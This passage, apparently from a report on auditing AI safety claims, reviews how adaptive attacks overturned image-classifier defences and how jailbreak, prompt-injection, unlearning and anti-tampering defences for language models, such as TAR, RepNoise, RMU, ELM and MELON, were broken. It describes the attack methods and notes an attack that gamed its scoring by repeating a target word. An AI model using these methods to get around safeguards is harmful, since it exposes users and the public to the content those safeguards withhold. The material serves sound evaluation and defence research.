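| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| PullBack and proJect | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

The five input attacks raised accuracy only from 0.26 to 0.28 on the model with representation rerouting, so an auditor who ran nothing else might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack raised accuracy to 0.66, recovering about nine tenths of the accuracy lost to unlearning. The input attacks did better against erasure of language memory, where they raised accuracy to 0.38, but they still missed most of the knowledge.

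TAR resisted the tampering attacks far better than the others, but it also ruined the model's longer answers. Gradient difference did similar damage and did not resist the attacks as well.

The fine-tuning data included biology papers, so some of the gains could have come from new learning. Che and colleagues had no reference model for measuring this. But one of their attacks, a single training step on 64 extracts from non-hazardous papers, raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. A model could hardly learn that much hazardous biology from one step on harmless text, so most of the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

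### How much the attacks overlap

A model's resistance to one attack helps predict its resistance to others only if the attacks exploit related weaknesses. Che and colleagues tested whether the 11 attacks do this by using principal component analysis, which looks for combinations of attacks that account for most of the differences between models. They measured how much each attack raised each model's WMDP-Bio accuracy. Three combinations explained 89% of the variation in these gains. If the attacks had been unrelated and their gains equally variable, three combinations would have explained only about 3/11, or 27%.

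Attacks that succeed or fail together add little to the detection probability. The 11 attacks in this study overlap too much for an auditor to multiply their failure rates as if they were independent. The input attacks overlap most, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97, so running a fifth after four have failed adds little. The tampering attacks overlap less, and even the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers often gave different results.

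The choice of models probably exaggerates the overlap. Some of the 65 were early copies that had lost little knowledge, so no attack could restore much. Differences in how much there was to recover would make the success rates of all the attacks appear to rise and fall together, as differences in size did for test suites. Che and colleagues reduced this problem, but did not eliminate it, by giving more weight to models with higher unlearning scores. They also left out two kinds of input attack (translating the questions and filling the prompt with many examples) because these consistently failed, so the 11 attacks are not a full sample of what they tried.

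### Using fine-tuning to predict input attacks

Auditors cannot test input attacks that have not been invented yet. They might still be able to set an upper limit on how much of a capability such attacks would recover, if tampering attacks such as fine-tuning reliably recover at least as much. On 64 of the 65 models, the stronger of the two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best of the five input attacks.

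A harder check used a held-out attack, which had played no part in building the suite or the defences. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) supplied a private input attack that only its own staff on the project knew about. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. This is decent evidence that fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate of what an unfamiliar input attack could do, but the five exceptions show that it doesn't always.

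The 65 results are not independent, because nearly all the models are copies taken at different stages of the same eight training runs. The Wilson interval for 60 successes, 0.83 to 0.97, assumes independence and is therefore too narrow. Even eight successes from eight independent methods would support a lower limit of only about 0.68. All the models come from one original with 8 billion weights, and Che and colleagues acknowledge that other original models may behave differently.

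An attack that closely estimates the most knowledge an attacker could recover is not necessarily the best for ranking models by their resistance. Deleting weights and fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles each recovered less knowledge than fine-tuning on biology, but their success tracked the private attack's success more closely. These milder attacks might therefore be more useful to a developer choosing between two versions of a model, while the harsher ones are better for an auditor who wants to know the worst case.

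The researchers also tried to predict how successful the best input attack would be on models from an unlearning method they had left out when fitting the prediction. Adding tampering attacks to a set of four predictors improved the fit from 0.77 to 0.83, where 1 would be perfect. The improvement is modest, but leaving out a whole method is a good design, and auditors can use the same design with planted models. In the earlier example of forty planted models, a forecast based on the first three types would have predicted a 100% recovery rate for the fourth, but the actual rate was zero.

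Predictions were weaker when the test changed instead of the attack. WMDP-Bio accuracy had a correlation of 0.64 with AISI's own evaluation of hazardous biology. Once Che and colleagues had accounted for that relationship, the success of most tampering attacks on WMDP-Bio did little to predict a model's performance on AISI's evaluation. A suite that performs well on one set of questions may therefore be a poor guide to another, so the planted capabilities should be close to those named in the claim.

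The ceiling also failed in a separate experiment on refusal. Fine-tuning beat the five single-turn input attacks on eight of nine models, but it generally did not beat Cascade, a private attack from Haize Labs that works over several turns of conversation. A ceiling that holds for simple input attacks may therefore be too low for more elaborate ones.

Where the ceiling holds, it is useful mainly when fine-tuning fails. If a well-tuned fine-tuning attack can't recover the knowledge, an attacker who can only send text probably can't either. If fine-tuning succeeds, a text-only attacker may still fail, as all five input attacks largely did against representation rerouting. So when a model's weights stay private, a successful tampering attack shows that the knowledge is still present, but not that customers can reach it.

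### Facts learned early and facts learned late

Planted models could mislead an auditor if artificial hiding differs from what removal methods leave behind, and Deeb and Roger's experiments give reason to worry about this. Their attack had a recovery rate of at least 88% for facts learned in pretraining. For invented birthdays that they had added by fine-tuning, the rate was under 35% with two of the unlearning methods. If the model knew nearly all the birthdays before unlearning, guessing alone would account for about 25 of those 35 percentage points, so little of the knowledge seems to have survived.

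How the model learned the facts is a likely explanation, but the facts themselves also differed. The invented birthdays had no connection to anything else the model knew, while a real historical event may appear in thousands of documents along with its causes and consequences. Teaching the same invented facts to one model during pretraining and to another by fine-tuning would separate these explanations.

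Either way, the result means that an auditor who makes planted models by teaching harmless facts and then applying the developer's unlearning method may really remove those facts. If the auditor still counts the models as planted, the suite's recovery score will be too low, because capabilities that are no longer there will be counted as misses. A developer could make the opposite mistake by finding that an unlearning method removes facts added by fine-tuning and assuming that it works equally well on knowledge from pretraining.

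Late additions can also make a suite look too strong, because locks added late may be unusually easy to break. In Greenblatt and colleagues' toy models, it took fewer examples to undo a password lock added late than one present from the start. Facts added late may be unusually easy to remove, which would push the recovery score in the opposite direction, but nobody has measured the two errors well enough to assume that they cancel out.

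Freezing the layers that hold the facts, as Deeb and Roger did for one of their models, solves the first problem because the facts certainly survive, but it doesn't make them resemble knowledge from pretraining. A developer training a new model could scatter harmless invented facts through the training text from the beginning, then hide them in copies of the finished model. This would be more realistic, but an outside auditor usually can't do it.

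The outsider can apply the developer's method to harmless facts the model already knows, such as the dates of historical events, and run the suite on the resulting model. If the attacks recover the dates, they have worked against the developer's method and on the right kind of knowledge. If they fail, the dates may be gone or the attacks may be too weak, so these models can't count in the recovery score's denominator without independent proof that the knowledge survived.

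### Checking planted models against known failures

An auditor can test whether planted models behave like real failures by comparing which attacks work on each. Chen and colleagues propose a suitable measure for software, called probabilistic coupling. For a given mutant and a given real fault, it is

coupling = (tests that detect both the mutant and the fault) / (tests that detect the mutant)

If two tests kill a mutant and one of them also exposes the real fault, the coupling is 0.5. A mutant with a coupling of 1 is an excellent stand-in for the fault, because any test that kills it also exposes the fault. Papadakis and colleagues found that most real faults had at least one mutant that behaved very much like them, but only about 1% of all mutants were even moderately similar, and the rest added noise to the score.

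For attacks, the counterpart of a real fault would be an unlearned model from which somebody has already recovered the knowledge. Suppose six of 11 attacks unlock a planted model that is locked with a password, and three of those six also recover knowledge from a model unlearned with representation rerouting. The planted model's coupling is 3/6, or 0.5, so an attack that unlocks it has an even chance of recovering knowledge from the rerouted model. If only three attacks unlock a second planted model and all three also work on the rerouted one, its coupling is 1. The second planted model is a better stand-in and should count for more when the auditor expects knowledge to be hidden the way rerouting hides it.

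Che and colleagues published 64 of their models, which auditors can use for this comparison. An auditor could build the planted models and finalize the suite before testing it on the published models, then check whether the recovery score matches the suite's success on them. If the suite recovers the knowledge from 90% of the planted models but from only 40% of the published models from which others have recovered it, the planted models are too easy.

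Even with a close match, a suite's success rate on known failures probably overstates its chance of finding the next one. An unlearned model joins the collection of known failures only after some attack has recovered its knowledge, so the collection omits models whose knowledge no existing attack can recover. Software fault databases have a similar bias, because a fault usually enters one only after a test has exposed it.

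## How adaptive attacks overturned published defences

The prior probability in Bayes' rule has to come from the record of earlier claims. The longest such record is of defences for classifiers against adversarial examples. Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly attacked published defences and compared the results with the original claims. Most of these attacks were adaptive, meaning the researchers designed or tuned them against the particular defence.

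### Ten detectors

Some defences try to detect adversarial examples and reject them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) re-examined ten such detectors from the first seven papers to propose them. It considered three kinds of attacker, one who doesn't know the detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows its type but not its exact weights.

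Carlini and Wagner tested ten published detectors of adversarial examples, using a stronger attack than the original papers had. As a result, six did much worse than their designers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them. One detector had caught 99% of the adversarial examples made by two simple methods. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and rejected 28% of ordinary images. An attacker with full knowledge of the detectors evaded all ten. Against that attacker, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

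One detector switches off random parts of the network, runs it many times on the same image, and flags the image if the answers vary. It still caught 60% of the adversarial examples from the first attack tailored to it. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to their loss function, the quantity the attack tries to improve, which varied too unevenly to guide the search. A better loss function raised the success rate to 98%. Had they stopped after the first attempt, they could have reported that the detector withstood an adaptive attack. They still consider it the only one of the ten detectors they tested that they did not completely break, because the attack had to change colour photographs about five times as much as before, although people still couldn't see the changes.

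### Gradients that lead nowhere

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss. The attack changes every pixel a little in the direction that makes a misclassification more likely, recalculates the gradient, and repeats. If a defence makes the gradient useless, the attack gets stuck even when adversarial examples exist nearby.

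In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call this problem obfuscated gradients and describe three causes. A defence may include a step such as rounding, whose gradient is zero or undefined. It may add randomness, so that each calculation gives a different gradient. Or it may process the image so many times that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous.

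Thermometer encoding is an example of the first. It replaces the brightness of each pixel with a row of ones and zeros, so that on a ten-level scale 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the row the same, so the attack has no useful gradient to follow. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to calculate the classifier's answer but a smooth approximation to calculate the gradient. This cut accuracy under attack from 50% to 0%. For defences that used randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

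"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, and none offered a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the paper's new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially.

### Adaptive tests that were still too weak

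Designers responded by testing their own defences with adaptive attacks. Almost none did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all 13 defences they took from three leading conferences, using only techniques that were already well known.

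The table gives some of the original claims and the results after re-attack. Two of the defences include adversarial training, which attacks the model throughout its training and teaches it to classify the resulting images correctly.

| Defence | Re-attacked by | Accuracy under attack, original test | Accuracy after re-attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Athalye and colleagues | 50% | 0% |
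| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Athalye and colleagues | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | Athalye and colleagues | 32.8% | 0% |
| Moving each image towards more typical ones | Athalye and colleagues | 46% | 9% |
| Keeping only the largest activations, with adversarial training | Tramèr and colleagues | 50% | 0.16% |
| Several networks trained to differ | Tramèr and colleagues | 48.4% | 0% |
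| Several networks combined by an error-correcting code | Tramèr and colleagues | 57% | Under 5% |
| Blending each image with others | Tramèr and colleagues | About 57% | 43.9% |

In the last row, the model scored 42.5% without the defence, so the blending had added almost nothing.

The networks trained to differ from one another had looked strong because the original attack took only ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Taking 50 steps lowered it to 20%, and 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Repeating the attack three times from different starting points lowered it to 7%, and a different kind of attack then lowered it to zero. The original paper had tried many attacks, but three of them were so similar that if one failed, the others probably would too.

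Other attacks used a loss function that ignored part of the defence. One detector adds random noise to an image and checks how much the classifier's scores change. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of adversarial examples. The standard attack made the classifier unusually confident in the wrong label, which made the altered images detectable. Tramèr and colleagues instead tried to reproduce the scores of an ordinary image from another class. The detector caught 10% to 17% of these images, and none once the attack also accounted for the noise.

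Some designers tested their defences only with adversarial examples made for an undefended model. One paper used this test on a defence that compresses each image before classifying it, and claimed over 75% accuracy when an attacker could change 55 pixels. An attack on the whole system, including the compression, succeeded after changing a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended model. Tramèr and colleagues say that even the best attacks transferred from another model typically succeed less than half the time, and so can't refute a claim of accuracy below roughly 50%.

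These mistakes were easier to make because the people who designed the defences also designed the tests. A designer who hopes an attack will fail has little reason to suspect a bug when it does. Many designers took an attack that had broken an earlier defence and reused it without adapting it to their own. The designers of random resizing dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible", and Athalye and colleagues then carried it out. In another case, the designers left out one of the usual steps when they implemented a standard attack.

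### What AutoAttack fixed

A standard set of attacks can prevent some of these errors. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with no settings for the user to choose. Two follow the gradient, starting with large steps and halving them when progress stalls. A third uses gradients in a different way. The fourth doesn't use gradients, so it can succeed where they are useless.

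The two gradient attacks differ in their loss function. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives the correct label. When p is almost exactly 1, the gradient is so close to zero that a computer rounds it to zero. If a classifier gives three labels scores of 5, 3 and 1, and the first is correct, p is about 0.87 and the gradient is usable. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 doesn't change the classifier's decisions, but the computer then rounds p to 1 and the gradient to zero, so the cross-entropy attack stops working.

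Croce and Hein's alternative is

loss = −(correct label's score − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

In the example, the loss is −(5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the scores by 1,000 leaves the loss at −0.5, because the factor cancels. The attack succeeds if it raises the loss above zero, because another label then scores higher than the correct one.

"Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks" tested AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Accuracy under attack was lower than originally reported for all but two models, and more than 10% lower for 13, even though nobody had adapted the attacks to the individual defences.

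With cross-entropy loss, AutoAttack's step-size rule beat the best of six ordinary versions of the attack on 32 of 43 models, and most of the exceptions were defences that obscured the gradient. But AutoAttack still can't identify which part of an unusual defence to target. Croce and Hein offer it as a minimal test, while Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the public leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack, covers more than 120 models, and also lists the best known accuracy for each one. A tailored attack can therefore correct the standard result.

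### Defences that lasted

Adversarial training was the main defence that held up. Athalye and colleagues could not push its accuracy below what its designers had claimed. Its accuracy under attack was 47% on a standard set of small colour photographs, so the designers' claim was accurate even though the defence fails on more than half of the images. They had attacked it hard themselves and reported what they found. The other defence that held up in that study was a variant of adversarial training whose designers had claimed only about 16% accuracy.

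Adding a second defence to adversarial training sometimes made models less robust. Accuracy under attack was 30% when thermometer encoding was added, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone. The encoding weakened the attack used during training, so the model learned to resist only weak attacks. Developers who train a model to resist fine-tuning could also make the mistake of training against weak attacks.

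According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training remains robust in practice but scales poorly to larger models, doesn't protect against other kinds of attack, and lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

Certified defences, such as the two that Jung and Szyller tested, have a mathematical guarantee. They can't fail within the guaranteed range if the proof and the code are correct. In 2020 this guarantee came with weaker protection, and Croce and Hein did not consider certified defences competitive with adversarial training for larger changes. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) notes that researchers have also attacked certified defences. A proof about small changes doesn't rule out attacks that use larger changes people still overlook.

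Rando and colleagues see little hope of similarly principled defences for language models, partly because nobody can formally define a harmful answer.

### Twelve language-model defences

By 2025, many researchers were testing language-model defences against fixed lists of old attack prompts. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argue that this was a worse way to test defences than the one image-model researchers had used a decade earlier. Their own attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences they tested, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12.

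Some of the defences target jailbreaks, and the others target prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material a model reads, such as an email. Three of the 12 add wording to the prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, four use a separate filter, and two rely on a secret that the attacker isn't supposed to know.

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of search, all of which propose an input, score the result, and use the score to improve the next attempt:

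- The gradient method estimates which changes to the words would help. They found it unreliable on text and used it against only one defence.
- The reinforcement learning method trains a language model to write attacks. It had five rounds to improve each attack and 32 separate sessions per task, and it could read how the defence worked.
- The evolutionary method keeps a varied pool of promising attempts and asks a language model to improve them, for up to 800 attempts per task.
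- The human method was an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded on 98% of tasks against RPO, a defence that adds optimised wording to the prompt, and on every task against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which both train the model on attacks. MetaSecAlign, which also trains the model on attacks, had reported a 2% attack success rate on a fixed benchmark, but the evolutionary search reached 96%. Data Sentinel checks for injections by testing whether the model can still repeat a secret key. The attack evaded this check and made the model perform the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

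The next table compares the remaining seven defences with a baseline without any defence. The fixed attack comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. The last column gives the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed with each defence in place.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, evolutionary search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, evolutionary search | Ordinary tasks completed |
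|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
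| MELON (checks the model's actions with a second, hidden prompt) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a useless defence tested on that model with that attack would have appeared to protect it perfectly. Running the suite on the original model as well, as Li and colleagues did with their input attack, would catch this error.

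The table also shows that some defences helped. PIGuard cut the attack success rate from 100% to 71% on Gemini and from 75% to 49% on GPT-5 Mini, but it also nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed.

On Llama 3.3 70B, the evolutionary search beat the MELON defence 76% of the time without any information about it and 95% of the time when given a description of how it worked.

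Human attackers were the most thorough. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the evolutionary search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the humans, since many people worked on each scenario and the search had a single run. The best individual succeeded in 75% of the scenarios, but the other two people who attempted all 29 did worse than the search. Most individual attempts failed. In the MELON scenarios, at most 2.4% of submissions succeeded against any model, so a few testers making a few attempts each could easily have concluded that MELON was secure.

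The attacks sometimes exploited the scoring instead of the defence. The reinforcement learning attack on StruQ learned to get a high score by repeating the target word until the model echoed it. Nasr and colleagues checked all successful attacks by hand to exclude cases like this.

Newer defences may do better. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports that an attack adapted from this study beat its defence in only 6.56% of 61 test cases on Gemini and 9.84% on Llama, with 200 attempts allowed per case. Allowing 500 attempts didn't raise the Gemini figure. However, the defence's designers ran the test themselves and chose a setting with an extra safety margin. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) says it is still unknown whether defences that control an AI agent's actions can withstand strong adaptive attacks.

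### What prior the record justifies

Across the four studies, adaptive attacks overturned 42 of 44 defences. That total exaggerates how often defences fail, because of how the researchers chose which ones to test.

| Study | How the researchers chose the defences | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | Detectors from the first seven papers to propose them | Evaded 10 of 10 |
| Athalye and colleagues | All the ICLR 2018 defences that claimed to withstand full access, except those with proofs | Defeated 7 of 9, one only partially |
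| Tramèr and colleagues | Conference papers that each illustrated a different idea | Circumvented 13 of 13 |
| Croce and Hein | More than 50 models from 35 papers | Reduced accuracy by more than 10% for 13 |
| Nasr and colleagues | A range of techniques, leaving out some that would block the attack by design | Bypassed 12 of 12 |

Researchers have good reason to choose defences they expect to break, since a failed attack is harder to publish. Tramèr and colleagues say they reported every defence they initially selected and expected at least one to resist. But Nasr and colleagues left out systems that plan their actions before reading any untrusted text, because the attack was guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They note that such systems suit only a limited set of tasks. Including them would have made defences look more successful.

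The ICLR study offers the fairest base rate because its sample was meant to include every defence of a certain kind. Two of nine claims survived, and the Wilson interval for that share runs from 6% to 55%. Both survivors used adversarial training, so the chance that a new defence based on another idea would survive is probably in the lower part of that range. Croce and Hein's larger sample looks more favourable, but their attacks weren't adaptive, so the models that did well may still have been vulnerable.

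The four adaptive-attack studies also share authors, including Nicholas Carlini, who worked on all of them. Their results are therefore good evidence of what experts can break, which matters most when a model's weights are published, but weaker evidence of what ordinary attackers can break.

If only its designers have tested a new input-blocking defence, a prior between 0.05 and 0.2 that their claim is true seems reasonable. If an independent suite with a detection probability of 0.9 then fails to break the defence, that probability rises to between 0.34 and 0.71. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.95 would require a detection probability of about 0.997.

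Passing the designers' own tests should not raise this prior, because nearly every defence in the record had passed such tests and the survival rate already reflects that. An auditor who raised a prior of 0.1 because of the developer's clean report would be counting the same evidence twice. For the same reason, repeating the developer's attacks adds little unless the auditor runs them better.

### From blocked inputs to removed capabilities

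These defences tried to stop certain inputs from working, not to remove knowledge. Removal could in principle do better, because no prompt can extract information that is absent. This justifies a higher prior that the capability is gone when a model never saw the relevant text, but not when an unlearning method merely suppresses the knowledge.

A result about refusal may not apply to missing knowledge. Nasr and colleagues overcame circuit breaking on every task when it was used to protect a model against harmful requests. But when Che and colleagues tried five input attacks on a model in which circuit breaking had been used for unlearning, they recovered almost nothing. Scrambled knowledge may be harder to reach through text than an answer that the model refuses to give, or the five attacks may have been too weak. Running the reinforcement learning attack on the unlearned model would help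 to show which explanation is right.

The permitted attacks also differ. Rando and colleagues point out that fine-tuning would make attacking an image classifier trivial, since the attacker could train it to be inaccurate. Researchers therefore excluded fine-tuning, so the work on image classifiers provides no evidence about how well claims hold up against tampering attacks.

The ways image attacks fail carry over to audits of removed knowledge better than the failure rates do. Athalye and colleagues list signs that an image attack is malfunctioning. Most of these signs have a plausible counterpart in such audits, although nobody has tested how reliable the counterparts are.

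| Sign that an image attack is malfunctioning | Possible counterpart for removed knowledge |
|---|---|
| It fails even with no limit on how much it may change the image | Fine-tuning on the test questions and their answers doesn't bring the score close to 100% |
| Attackers without access to the weights do better than attackers with it | Prompts recover more than fine-tuning does |
| Random changes succeed where the guided search fails | Random rewordings recover knowledge that an automated search missed |
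| One large step works better than many small ones | A short fine-tuning run recovers more than a long one |

Training on the answers only checks that the fine-tuning works, which is worth knowing before treating its failure as evidence.

Another of their signs, a success rate that stays flat when the attack may make larger changes, doesn't transfer from images to capability removal. On images, a flat rate means something is wrong with the attack, because enough distortion will fool any classifier. But an auditor would also expect a flat rate from a model that has really lost the knowledge, as long as the attack doesn't teach it anything new. Running the same attack on a planted model would help to tell a faulty attack from lost knowledge.

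## How claims of removed capabilities have fared

Claims that unlearning has removed knowledge from a language model have a shorter track record than claims that a defence stops hostile inputs. The tests of unlearning are also harsher, because outsiders can usually change the model's weights. Most of the early re-examinations date from 2024, but several of the methods attacked in them were still being tested in August 2026.

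### Relearning from related text

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested whether harmless public text could bring back unlearned knowledge. They applied several unlearning methods to Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, targeting hazardous biology and cybersecurity. They then chose 15 WMDP questions, found public articles on the same subjects, and had a language model write paragraphs of general background. They made sure none of these paragraphs directly answered a test question.

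After fine-tuning on the paragraphs, the models answered 70 questions in their own words, and another language model rated the answers from 1 to 10. For a model unlearned by gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the unwanted text less accurately, the average rating rose from 1.27 to 6.2, close to its rating before unlearning. Some of the rise may reflect restored fluency, because unlearned models often write gibberish and the ratings measured how relevant and useful an answer looked.

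A second experiment is harder to explain that way. Hu and colleagues used gradient ascent to make a model unlearn questions and answers about ten invented authors from TOFU, then fine-tuned it on some of the same material, leaving out every mention of one book by each author. After light unlearning, the model produced the missing titles more than 70% of the time. It could not have guessed invented titles, so its weights must still have held them. Heavier unlearning made the titles harder to recover.

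In a toy example of how fine-tuning can recover unlearned text, researchers trained a model on lists of common names in which "Anthony Mark" recurred, unlearned the lists, and then fine-tuned the model on passages that stopped at "Anthony". When the pair had appeared seven times in each list, the longest fine-tuning run brought "Mark" back in every test. When it had appeared three times, the run succeeded in 23% of tests, and when it had appeared once, the run always failed. Unlearning had made each name less likely but left the association between them. In a similar test, fine-tuning on gibberish recovered the pair only 9% of the time, so an auditor who fine-tunes on unrelated text may be running a weak attack.

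The attack on RMU, a method from Li and colleagues which scrambles activations, easily recovered multiple-choice answers but not sentence completions. It worked much better when the attacker knew which layer RMU had altered.

Łucki and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) using a wider range of attacks, including the prefix search that Feng and colleagues later examined. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) reports that Łucki and colleagues also restored capabilities by editing activations. Deeb and Roger reported their high recovery rates in 2024 too, so by the end of that year there was good evidence that common unlearning methods mostly suppressed knowledge acquired in pretraining.

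### Recovery by prompting alone

In June 2025, Jang and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods by changing only the prompts, not the models' weights. They reworded questions, translated them, added worked examples, and put irrelevant text in front of them. Irrelevant Hindi text was unusually effective against ELM (erasure of language memory). Zephyr-7B answered 66.5% of WMDP-Bio questions correctly before unlearning, about 30% after ELM, and 57.3% after ELM when the Hindi text preceded each question.

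The same text also made the right answers much easier for linear probes to read from the ELM model's activations. A probe that finds nothing on plain questions is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

None of the other seven methods showed a comparable gain, and Jang and colleagues concluded that RMU and TAR had robustly removed the knowledge. A test with prompts can't support that conclusion. Che and colleagues used tampering attacks to recover most of what an RMU model seemed to have lost, and TAR had already failed under fine-tuning in 2024.

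The RMU model gave a valid letter for only 40% of the questions, and about 40% of those letters were correct. The researchers scored every other answer at the 25% guessing rate, so the model's overall score was 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 25%, or 31%. The model did better than chance when it gave a valid letter, though it may have been answering the easier questions.

### Small changes that undid TAR and RepNoise

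In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined two defences against fine-tuning, TAR and RepNoise. They used the designers' published models and mostly stayed within the designers' stated limits.

RepNoise pushes a model's internal representations of harmful questions and answers towards random noise. Its designers said that this removes harmful information, but they measured whether the model complied with harmful requests, so their results concern refusal. After fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, the defended model still refused more than 90% of the test questions.

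The version of TAR used in the experiments on removing knowledge scrambles the model's representations of bioweapons-related text, then applies TAR's usual training against simulated attacks. Its designers had tested it against 28 "adversaries" and claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

| Change to the evaluation | Effect on RepNoise | Effect on TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the attack five times with different random seeds | At two learning rates, the most harmful run almost matched the undefended model | The best run exceeded 60% on WMDP-Bio for each of three attacks that had failed or partly failed |
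| Using a standard training program instead of the designers' own | The attack broke the defence more consistently | The attacks became steadier and generally more successful |
| Changing the learning rate more gradually | Not tested | The attack recovered most of the lost accuracy every time |
| Asking questions in the model's usual chat format, with no fine-tuning | Not tested | The first release rose from about 25% to over 45%, but the second did not |
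| Fine-tuning on material that should not teach the missing content | 100 harmless examples largely restored harmful answers | Text that the model was supposed to keep largely restored its accuracy |

The result in the first row required no new attack. The RepNoise designers' code never shuffled the training examples, so repeating their test would have given the same result each time. With shuffling, some runs failed and others succeeded. The originally reported scores for both defences fell within the range that Qi and colleagues observed, so the designers had reported real results, but from too few runs.

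The learning-rate result came from studying how TAR worked. In the attacks that failed, the first few training steps produced very large gradients, which probably damaged the model before it could relearn anything. Starting with a lower learning rate avoided this. TAR had made one style of training unstable, much as some image defences had obstructed the gradients that attackers needed.

The last row is the most direct evidence against removal, because fine-tuning on text that lacks the missing knowledge should not bring it back. TAR's result is complicated by its designers' finding that an early version of its retain set, the text used to preserve the model's other knowledge, mistakenly included a lot of biology. Running the same fine-tuning on a reference model would show how much a model could learn from that text.

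The TAR designers removed the stray biology text and released a second version. This version no longer had the weakness to the chat format, but it often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It answered 4.8% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 74.4% for the original model. Both releases also complied more often with other kinds of harmful requests. On one set of requests, compliance rose from 22% to 58% with the first release and to 32% with the second.

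### What the designers could reply

The designers had stated limits to their defences. The RepNoise paper warned, as Qi and colleagues report, that high learning rates could break the defence. The TAR paper reported that fine-tuning a small add-on, instead of all the weights, largely defeated its defence. Both papers considered only fine-tuning attacks, and the TAR paper assumed an attacker with limited computing power. A defence can be useful within such limits, and Qi and colleagues accept that both defences may make attacks harder for some attackers.

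This is a reasonable answer to someone who breaks RepNoise with an extreme learning rate, but not to the repeated runs, which used the designers' own settings. TAR's reported limit was also easy to miss, because the main table gave the average over all 28 adversaries. Twenty of these were the same kind of fine-tuning on one dataset with different settings, and only two used the add-on that defeated the defence. In an invented example, if 26 attacks left accuracy at 25% and two raised it to 65%, the average would be about 28%, but an attacker would use one of the two that reached 65%.

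Qi and colleagues recommend that developers say exactly which modifications a defence should withstand, then test it with the strongest attacks they can design for it within those limits. They compare this to how safes are rated, where one certificate means a safe withstood an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. They also ask for repeated runs, several measures of safety, a broad check for lost abilities, and more emphasis on the worst result than on the average. They warn against describing a method as "unlearning" or "forgetting" when the information may remain in the model.

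### Thousands of steps or several hundred

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a general gap between developers' and outsiders' tests of defences. Papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but when other researchers test the defences, the best last only several hundred fine-tuning steps.

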